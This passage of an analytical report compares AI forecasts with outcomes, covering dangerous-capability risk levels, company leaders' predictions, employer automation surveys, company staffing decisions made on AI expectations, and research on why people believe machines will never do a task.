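Outsiders have also tried to forecast dangerous capabilities. Participants in the AI Digest survey, who predicted FrontierMath scores well, also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels during 2025. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the outcomes, which are enough to calculate the Brier scores.

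| Change in OpenAI's risk level | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy: low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion: medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | none |

The three settled forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the group, but the error on biological and chemical risk is informative because many participants explained their reasoning. They doubted that AI could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's definition, the risk level would also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2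 did.

People easily underestimate the chance that at least one of two conditions will be met. If one has a 10% chance and the other an independent 25% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.75, or about 33%. A forecaster who thinks mainly about the less likely condition will give a much lower figure.

The survey's questions also depended on decisions by OpenAI, which could change the rules, so forecasters had to predict how cautious the company would be as well as how the technology would develop. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its four risk levels with two, High and Critical, and moved persuasion out of the framework. In July it applied the High level for biology to a model for the first time, as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

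### A biology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of this problem in a 2025 study by asking about a test score. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, among other things, when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most of the experts said around 2030, but when the institute and the test's developers checked, OpenAI's o3 had already done it. o3 was released in April 2025, so those forecasts were about five years too late.

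The error mattered because the experts' estimates of danger depended on such capabilities. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability. At least by the experts' own reasoning, someone who planned on 0.3% until 2030 would have been using the wrong figure from the start.

However, a high test score does not prove that AI helps people do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

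Those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a large benefit from AI. When the researchers pooled the results of the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

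The experts' forecast was about the test, so the trial does not make it correct. But the trial suggests that they may have been wrong about the score and roughly right to doubt that AI would soon make novices dangerous. A company that has to set its safeguards before such trials finish can reasonably act on the test score, because underestimating the danger could do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

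### Asking which evidence would change a forecast

Google DeepMind's critical levels include AI research because models that speed it up could make other risks harder to manage. To assess this capability, the company may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside tests. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight specialists and ten superforecasters how likely the speed of AI progress was to triple for a two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

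METR also asked participants how their forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain results. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, close to the specialists' 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would change the forecasts little, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. Asking these questions is a good way to choose an alert threshold, because a test result that everyone expects gives no reason to change plans.

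The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. The specialists gave each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, a median chance above 18%, while the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a threefold speed-up. With so few participants, these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that better capability tests would settle only part of the argument about risk.

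METR later estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which makes the superforecasters' 8% look low. However, METR measured progress differently, and the pilot's question requires a larger increase over two years.

### Company leaders' public predictions

The best-known forecasts come from the heads of AI companies, and people who check them disagree widely about how accurate they are. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a public record of prominent predictions, had resolved five by early September and marked four as missed, including all three from company leaders.

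| Forecaster | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years of 2016 | Missed |
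| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Hit |

Much of the disagreement is about how to treat a forecast that comes true late, and Amodei's prediction is the best example. A little over seven months after he made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their shared programs. The share was around 90% on some teams, and counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the overall figure closer to 90%. Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly".

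Redwood Research applied the prediction only to Anthropic, a generous reading because Amodei had spoken of code in general. It still expected the 90% mark to take nine to 15 months, instead of Amodei's three to six. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Fortune (2026) reported that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI was writing all of their own code. These individual accounts are weaker evidence than a company-wide figure.

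The midpoint of Amodei's range is four and a half months and the midpoint of Redwood Research's is 12 months, a delay by a factor of 2.7. That is within the factor of three that Todd's rule allows, but the forecast is still a miss if it is scored on whether the event happened by the deadline. The size of the delay is more useful to a planner who needs to know what AI will do within two years, while the missed deadline would matter more to someone who had signed a contract for the autumn of 2025.

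In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a blogger's yearly review, marks this as false. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about eight months after the deadline, so McLau came far closer than most AI researchers had.

The results also depend on which predictions are graded. Of the 12 that the blogger graded, nine predicted faster progress than occurred, but the review notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect fast progress. AI Forecast Ledger has a similar bias, because it collects the "loudest" predictions. Predictions with early deadlines also settle first, and these are the most likely to be premature. The ledger had six more predictions still open and rated three of them as on track.

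Wording accounts for more of the difference. Altman wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which no outcome could strictly disprove. The ledger graded Hinton by whether the number of radiologists fell, although the sentence it quotes is about how well deep learning would read scans. Yudkowsky's hit came from a bet in which he had put the chance of Olympiad gold at 16% or more, against 8% for his opponent, the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He deserves credit for giving the higher figure, but a forecast of 16% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.71. A ledger that records only hits and misses leaves out these probabilities.

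Company leaders also gain from appearing right, and from persuading investors and recruits that progress is fast. Redwood Research was more troubled that Amodei had not publicly corrected his error than by the error itself, and suggested that Anthropic publish its figures and explain clearly how it measured them. It also praised him for making a prediction specific enough to check.

In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described them as matching the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, working alone for days or weeks, and interacting with the physical world. AI could meet some of these conditions and fail others, so people looking at the same systems could again disagree about whether the forecast came true.

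According to SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, Altman conceded a different kind of error in an interview reported in August 2026, saying that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had overestimated how quickly AI would change the economy. He had expected rapid change after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He blamed economic inertia and a lack of good products, and admitted that he still copied messages between applications by hand, although OpenAI sold software that could do it.

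## Employers' forecasts and the staffing plans built on them

Altman was talking about the whole economy, but employers have made the same mistake about their own workplaces, as figures from the World Economic Forum show. The Forum, the foundation behind the annual meeting in Davos, regularly surveys large companies about the future of jobs. In four of its reports, published between 2018 and 2025, employers estimated how much of their work machines were doing and how much machines would do a few years later. The later reports therefore provide a rough check on the earlier forecasts.

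### Machines' share of the work

For the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, 313 companies with a combined total of more than 15 million employees estimated that machines, including software, did 29% of the work, measured in hours. They expected that share to reach 42% by 2022. The forum announced the results under the title *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025*.

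In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, employers still expected machines to account for 47% of the time spent on existing tasks by 2025, about equal to people's share. *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* put the machines' current share at 34%, one percentage point higher than in 2020.

| Report | Machines' share at the time | Employers' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
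| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22%, plus 30% shared with people | 34%, plus 33% shared with people, by 2030 |

The 2018 forecast is the easiest to check because it was for 2022, and the forum collected the answers for its 2023 report in 2022 and 2023. Employers had expected machines' share to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 5. In 2023 they again forecast 42%, this time for 2027.

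The pandemic does not easily explain the second miss. The 2020 report came out in October, when employers already knew about the lockdowns and said they were adopting technology faster.

The 2025 forecast is harder to check because the World Economic Forum changed its categories. Its earlier surveys divided all work between people and machines, but the *Future of Jobs Report 2025* added a third category for work done by a combination of both. Employers said that 47% of tasks were done mainly by people, 22% mainly by technology, and 30% by a combination. On paper, machines' share fell from 34% to 22% just as companies were adopting generative AI.

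Whether the 47% forecast came true depends on how one divides the shared work. If half of it counts as machine work, the mach​ines' share is 22 + 15 = 37%. To reach 47%, 25 of the 30 shared points, or 83%, would have to count as machine work. That seems too much for work that employers described as a combination, so the forecast was probably about ten points too high.

The survey question is also flawed. In 2023, the World Economic Forum asked what proportion of the time spent on each task "cannot be automated" and is therefore spent by staff. This treats everything people still do as something machines cannot do. A company that could automate its invoices but has not done so cannot answer correctly. The published shares are supposed to show how much work has been automated, but some respondents may have reported how much could be.

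The sample of companies and countries also changed between surveys, growing from 313 companies in 2018 to 803 in 2023 and more than 1,000 in 2025. These changes could easily account for a one-point difference between two reports. They are less likely to explain the gap between an expected rise of 13 points and a reported rise of 5, although all of these figures are managers' estimates rather than measured hours.

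### Which work, and how many jobs

Employers also changed their forecasts of which work machines would take over. In 2018 they thought machines did 19% of reasoning and decision-making, and expected this to reach 28% by 2022. In 2023 they expected 35% by 2027. Over the same period they lowered their expectations for physical and manual work. Newer exposure scores also shifted towards office work.

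Forecasts for individual occupations changed quickly. In the 2023 report, employers expected graphic design jobs to grow moderately. Two years later, graphic design was just outside the ten jobs they expected to shrink fastest. A student who chose a three-year design course because of the first report would have seen the forecast reversed before graduating.

In 2018 the World Economic Forum estimated that 75 million jobs might disappear by 2022 and 133 million new ones might emerge. The companies it surveyed expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The forum extended their answers to large employers worldwide, which made both figures about 76 times as large, and it advised caution about the result. A similar exercise in 2023 estimated 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost ones by 2027, a net loss of 14 million compared with the net gain of 58 million in the 2018 estimate.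 These totals also reflect many factors besides technology, including economic growth and the green transition, so they are poor evidence of whether AI will add or remove jobs overall.

### McKinsey's revised dates

Employers overestimated how fast they would automate, but the experts McKinsey consulted underestimated what machines would be able to do. In 2017 McKinsey's research institute began publishing estimates of when technology would match people at capabilities such as understanding language, and it revised them after ChatGPT came out.

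McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) bases its capability forecast on experts' estimates of when technology will match the median worker, and later the top quarter of workers, at each capability. It applies those dates to more than 2,100 work activities, which together make up about 850 occupations. To forecast adoption, it then adds time for companies to build a working product, for the product to become cheaper than the people who do the work, and for its use to spread.

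McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* gives experts' estimates, from before and after generative AI arrived, of when AI would reach the median worker's level.

| Capability | Estimated in 2017 | Estimated in 2023 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem-solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
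| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Recognising social and emotional cues | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Sensory perception | no change | no change | 0 |

For creativity and reasoning, the new date was the year of publication. The experts thought technology had already reached that level, two decades or more earlier than previously forecast.

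The early end of McKinsey's forecast range was a better guide than the middle. In 2017 McKinsey estimated that AI would reach median-level language understanding in 2027 at the earliest, and in 2023 it moved that date to 2023. The earliest date was therefore off by four years, while the middle of the range was off by about 30. A company that planned for 2055 would have treated its call centres and legal departments as safe for a generation, while one that planned for the earliest date would have been only slightly surprised.

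McKinsey changed its adoption forecast much less. In 2017 its middle scenario had half of all working time automated by about 2053, and in 2023 it moved that date to 2045. Better language skills in AI don't make companies' purchasing any faster, and in countries with low wages AI has to become very cheap before it saves money. A small revision was reasonable, given how slowly the employers in the forum's surveys automated.

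McKinsey's treatment of its uncertainty is harder to defend. The gap between its early and late scenarios narrowed from 35 years to 30, which it attributed to greater confidence among the experts. But the experts had just discovered that some of their dates were wrong by more than 20 years, which is normally a reason to widen a range.

The revision also changed which workers seemed exposed. McKinsey had estimated that technology could take over 16% of the work of managing and developing staff, and it raised that estimate to 49%. Its estimate for building and farm work rose by only about four percentage points. Employers in the forum's 2018 and 2020 surveys expected managing people, among other work, to remain mostly human.

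McKinsey doesn't specify a test for any of its capability dates. "Median human performance" at creativity could mean many things, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for these forecasts. McKinsey changed them because experts revised their judgements after seeing ChatGPT, and the remaining dates for social skills, between 2030 and 2035, also depend on expert judgement.

### Two companies that cut too early

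Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of an employer that relied on AI and then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna had already stopped most hiring. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it did not replace people who left.

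In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people for customer service again, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using the assistant, and said later that year that it was doing the work of 853 agents. The original claim about the volume of work was therefore roughly right. But Klarna had wrongly assumed that because the assistant could answer most chats, it could also satisfy the customers who had the remaining problems.

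Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a simpler error. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to answer them. In August the bank apologised, said that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them. The bank could have checked its own call numbers before deciding to cut the jobs.

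### A company that AI overtook

Chegg, an American company that sold homework help by subscription, made the opposite mistake. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, it forecast revenue of roughly $750 million for the year, slightly less than the year before. In effect, it assumed that students would keep paying for answers they could now get free from a chatbot.

In May the chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that Chegg had seen no effect from ChatGPT until March, but that it was now slowing growth in new customers. The shares lost almost half their value in a day. Chegg had already announced its own assistant, built on GPT-4. Revenue for the year was about $716 million and kept falling. In 2025 the company cut 22% of its staff in May and 45% of the remaining staff in October, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google.

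Chegg got almost no warning from its sales figures because they measured students' adoption of ChatGPT, which lagged ChatGPT's ability to answer their questions by about four months and then caught up quickly. Chegg would have learned more by testing ChatGPT on a few hundred of its own customers' questions in December 2022.

An earlier start might not have saved Chegg. It could have built an assistant sooner, but it would still have been charging for something that students could get free elsewhere. Preparing might have meant selling the company or moving into another product.

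### Layoffs for AI that has not arrived

When a company says it is cutting jobs because of AI, it may mean that software already does the work, or that managers expect it to. Salesforce, which sells business software, gave an example of the first in September 2025, when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 and that AI agents were handling around half of customer conversations. The company had moved some of the support staff it no longer needed to other jobs.

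The second kind seems to be more common. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 and published the results in *Harvard Business Review*. Some 60% said that their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, and 29% that they were hiring fewer people for that reason. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. Comparing the 60% with the 2% exaggerates the gap a little, because the 60% includes small and moderate cuts. But 21% reported large cuts in anticipation of AI, which is still about ten times the 2%.

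*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, covered a broader range of companies and found much smaller effects. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees in the same countries expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

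The two surveys are difficult to reconcile. The four-country survey is the better guide to overall employment because its sample of firms was designed to represent each economy. An executive can also truthfully report a cut "in anticipation of AI" even if the cut was small or the company would have made it anyway.

Layoff announcements are inconclusive evidence of how AI affects staffing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts in the United States, counted 1.2 million in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. Some employers may have cited AI to avoid discussing falling sales, and others probably used AI to cut jobs without saying so. The count also excludes positions that companies left unfilled because of AI, and it does not distinguish cuts based on systems that already work from cuts based on systems that employers expect to work later.

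Years before generative AI, large shares of employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys expected to cut staff. In 2018, half of the companies expected automation to reduce their full-time staff by 2022. In 2020, 43% planned reductions because of new technology. In the latest survey, 41% foresaw cutting staff whose skills had become obsolete, and 73% planned to speed up automation, down from 80% in 2023. The questions differ too much to show a trend.

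### What a probability does to a plan

Employers cannot avoid acting on beliefs like these, because doing nothing is also a plan. A small calculation shows how much the exact belief matters. Suppose that preparing for an AI system costs a company 1 unit, whether or not the system arrives, and that being caught unprepared costs 10. A unit might be a million dollars spent on retraining staff, putting records in order and testing products. If the probability of arrival is p, preparing is cheaper when

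10 × p > 1

or when p is above 10%.

| Probability of arrival | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of preparing | Cheaper choice | Most that a reliable early warning is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("never") | 0 | 1 | do nothing | 0 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 1 | do nothing, but watch | 0.81 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1 | prepare | 0.75 |

A manager who puts the chance of the system arriving at 25% should prepare now, while one who puts it at 9% should wait, even though both think it probably won't arrive. A manager who says "never" would also wait, but a slight change in the evidence would reverse the decision of the manager at 9%.

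The last column shows the value of a reliable warning that comes early enough for the company to prepare. With the warning, a company at 9% would prepare only if the system was on its way, at an expected cost of 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. Without it, the expected cost is 0.9. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.81 for the warning, for example by testing each new model on its own work. A manager who is certain that the system will never arrive has no reason to pay for tests, and so is likely to find out later than other managers if that is wrong.

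The threshold for p rises if preparation only partly works. If preparation prevents 60% of the damage, it saves 6 units instead of 10, and p has to exceed 1/6, or about 17%. For a company like Chegg, whose product a free chatbot could replace, preparation might have prevented much less than 60%.

Cutting staff requires a much higher probability than preparing does. Suppose that dismissing a team saves 1 unit if AI can do its work, but costs 3 in rehiring, training and lost customers if it can't. Cutting pays only when

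1 × p > 3 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 75%. With these figures, a company that puts the chance at anything between 10% and 75% should prepare for the system and keep its people. Employers who cut jobs in anticipation are acting as if they were confident, and the forum's series gives them little reason to be. The costs are invented, and a company whose staff are easy to replace would have a lower threshold. But Commonwealth Bank didn't need a forecast at all, because it could have waited a few weeks to see whether the calls went down.

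### When waiting is the better choice

Waiting can be cheaper even when the probability is well above 10%, if a company will soon learn more and will still have time to act. Take the company that puts the chance at 25%, and suppose that within a year it will know for certain whether the system is coming. It can prepare now for 1 unit, or wait and prepare only if it has to. Let q be the chance that the system arrives during that year and catches the company unprepared. Waiting then has an expected cost of

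10 × q + 1 × (0.25 − q)

If q is 3%, this comes to 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.52, about half the cost of preparing now. If q is 15%, it comes to 1.50 + 0.10 = 1.60, so the company should start preparing at once. The two choices cost the same when q is about 8%.

The date therefore matters as much as the overall probability. A company that needs three months to prepare and tests new models every month can wait longer than a hospital that needs five years to train specialists. Waiting also makes sense when early versions are likely to be poor, as the first software for reading mammograms was.

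Prices are another reason to hold off. A company that builds its own system this year may find next year that a supplier sells a better one for less. Cleaning up records and writing down how staff handle difficult cases are useful with any supplier, so both are sensible first steps.

Employers can also act on a forecast in steps. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs. He said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of about 26,000 such jobs, or 7,800, within five years. Two years later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, while IBM's total employment had risen because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople. The forecast still had three years to run and looked far too high, but IBM could undo a hiring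 pause much more easily than 7,800 redundancies.

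## Why people conclude that machines will never do a task

A manager who is sure that AI will never do a particular job has no reason to test whether it can, so it matters where that certainty comes from. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested an answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was replying to people who accepted that machines could do many things but insisted that nobody would ever make one do "X". Their suggestions for X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

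Turing observed that people rarely gave reasons for claiming that machines would never do a task, and he thought that most of these claims came from unconscious generalisation. Over a lifetime, a person sees thousands of machines that are ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for even a slightly different one. The person concludes that all machines must be like that, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Turing thought that many of the limits people had seen in machines by 1950 came from very small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits.

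This reply shows that the claims lacked support but doesn't prove them false. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

Turing also answered a more careful argument, that humans can't be machines because nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every situation. Rules for obeying a traffic light, for example, might not cover red and green showing together. Turing agreed that nobody could write such a complete set of rules, but replied that human behaviour might still follow laws that nobody has discovered. As an illustration, he had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Levy and Murnane made the same inference 54 years later, when they doubted that a machine could turn left across traffic because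 people couldn't state the rules for doing it.

### How the forecasts went wrong

Turing's explanation fits some of the best-known wrong forecasts about AI, but others had different causes, and several were too bold.

| Forecast | Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: machines will never match a qualified translator | Too cautious | Assumed that people must write down everything the machine knows |
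| Levy and Murnane, 2004: hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn | Too cautious | Assumed that programmers must find the rules |
| Forecasters, 2021: 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022 | Too cautious | Had only a few months of scores, and training methods then improved |
| Chegg, 2023: revenue will barely fall | Too cautious | Watched sales instead of testing the chatbot |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Too bold | Treated reading scans as the whole job |
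| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars for the public within five years | Too bold | Took demonstrations as evidence of reliability |
| Employers, 2018: machines will do 42% of work by 2022 | Too bold | Overestimated how fast companies would adopt the technology |

Only Bar-Hillel said "never". The other cautious forecasters gave a low figure or expressed doubt, though a planner might well have treated either as "never".

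When someone concludes that machines will never do a task, others often suspect wounded pride, wishful thinking about that person's job, or an inability to picture rapid growth. Researchers have tested all three explanations, with mixed results.

### Wounded pride

Santoro and Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. They wondered whether people respond to advances in AI by changing their idea of what makes humans special. In 2023 they published five studies, with 5,111 participants in total.

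*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study of 20 human traits. Ten were traits that AI shares to some extent, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. Two hundred people rated humans and AI on each trait, and their ratings broadly confirmed this division. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human.

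Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. Later studies examined other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. Ratings of the traits that AI shares did not fall, although the researchers had expected them to, and people considered logic as important to being human as before.

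These results concern what people value, and participants did not predict whether a machine would ever have a sense of humour. Someone could call humour essential to humanity and still expect AI to be funny within five years. Monin told Simmons that AI "won't" take over a whole range of such skills, but the experiments did not test that claim. The studies took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so the effect may be stronger or weaker now.

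A similar preference may affect career choices. *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who see automation as a threat to their job prospects value creativity more. If they value it because they think AI can't be creative, that belief may be a poor basis for choosing a career. McKinsey's experts thought that AI had already reached the median worker's level of creativity in 2023.

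### Redefining the skill

Turing also found that describing how a machine might do one of the things on the list did not impress people, because they thought any mechanical method "really rather base". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it, so even an excellent sonnet would not have been enough.

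Monin heard the same response to modern systems. After each advance, people said that the systems were only mimicking and matching patterns, and weren't really intelligent. He objected that humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

Changing a definition can be reasonable. The organisers of the main machine translation contest replaced easy texts with harder ones because the old texts no longer separated good systems from bad. They announced the change and did not deny what earlier systems had achieved. Frey and Osborne's revision is harder to defend. In 2013 they expected the difficulty of creative work to protect art directors and writers from automation. Ten years later they expected it to protect only work that is really new. The narrower claim may be true, but it doesn't make the 2013 forecast for art directors any more accurate.

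Bold forecasters also revise their claims, as Hinton did when he narrowed his forecast about radiologists. Because both sides do this, it is hard to treat the habit as a bias against machines. Such revisions make old forecasts look better than they were unless someone scores them on their original wording.

### Other people's jobs

Many workers expect AI to change the labour market but not their own job. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence’s future impact on employment* (Barrera-Jimenez, Arroyo-Barrigüete and colleagues, 2025) found that workers expect AI to affect others' jobs more than their own. Professors who interviewed employees in many companies heard something similar, according to IÉSEG's *Workplace automation*. Whatever their role, employees generally thought that other roles were more at risk, or that they were safer than colleagues in the same role.

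The most quoted figures are weaker evidence of this bias than they seem. In a December 2025 survey reported in the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 10% of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

Both answers can be correct. If an industry of 100 workers is about to lose ten, all 100 are right to expect layoffs and 90 are right to think that they will keep their jobs. The two questions also differ because one is about worry and the other about expectation. Fortune (2026) reports a similar contrast between two polls: 18% of American workers thought that new technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, while about 60% of voters expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. A bias is easier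 to detect when people compare themselves with colleagues who do the same work, because most of them can't be safer than average unless a few are in much greater danger.

Some evidence suggests that workers overestimate their own risk. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within one year at 13% on average.

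Hartley and colleagues then looked at job advertisements and at how many people left their jobs. They found no statistically significant effect of AI in the occupations most exposed to it, and concluded that the fears had not come true. That conclusion is slightly premature, because even the earliest two-year forecasts run into 2027. They did not ask about job loss in the first round, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. But those users put their risk of losing a job to AI within two years at 25% on average. If the losses were spread evenly over the two years, about one user in eight would have lost a job to AI in the first year, and the data rule out anything close to that.

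The average also includes a large group who feel safe. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%, compared with 40% of users. Expected risk also rose by 3.2 percentage points for every extra ten hours of use a week, even among people in similar occupations. Perhaps people who watch AI do a central part of their work stop thinking that machines could never do it. People who already feel threatened might also use AI more to keep up.

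### Telling people a date

If people rule out automation because it seems remote, a nearer date should change their minds. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a given year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A control group received no date.

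UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the three texts together slightly raised concern about unemployment but did not change opinions on policy. The earlier dates generally raised concern about job loss no more than the later ones did, and they did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found that date more believable.

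Menon and Zhang call these beliefs stubborn. They may be right, but a short text about unnamed experts is weak evidence that a sensible reader might give little weight. People who ignored the 2026 date were also right about jobs, even if not about what AI would be able to do. The experiment suggests that a forecast alone won't persuade someone who says "never", but leaves open whether a demonstration would.

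### Evidence from people who plan

Most of these participants were members of the public, who don't decide how many people to train or hire. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, studied people who do. They wrote to every licensed tax adviser in Germany and analysed 1,736 replies, mostly from people who run small firms. The advisers estimated the share of core tasks in four occupations that existing technology could automate. Some then saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

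| Occupation | Official estimate of automatable tasks | Advisers whose own estimate was lower | Average rise after seeing all four official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The advisers changed their estimates least for their own occupation. That fits the idea that people make an exception for themselves, although the difference from auditors is tiny.

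Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers systematically underestimate automation, but the figures show only that the advisers gave lower estimates than the institute did. The official figure is an expert rating that counts every core task equally, and nobody has checked it by having software do the work. For clerks, the official figure is 100%, so the advisers couldn't have given a higher estimate. A tax adviser who has watched clerks deal with missing receipts and confused clients may know something that the rating leaves out.

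Whoever was right, the new information did not change the advisers' plans to hire or dismiss staff, or their job advertisements. They did expect higher revenue and planned more training. An employer can therefore become much less certain that machines will never do a task, and still keep the same number of staff.

Some managers may also resist AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. A video about AI displacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, compared with a neutral video. About two thirds of the managers who saw it therefore scored below the neutral group's average. A video about productivity gains had no significant effect on average.

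The managers in the first group became less willing to use AI and rated its benefits lower after learning that it can replace people, though this gave them little reason to think it less capable. A manager who says "AI will never do this here" may partly mean that they don't want it to.

### How people misjudge growth

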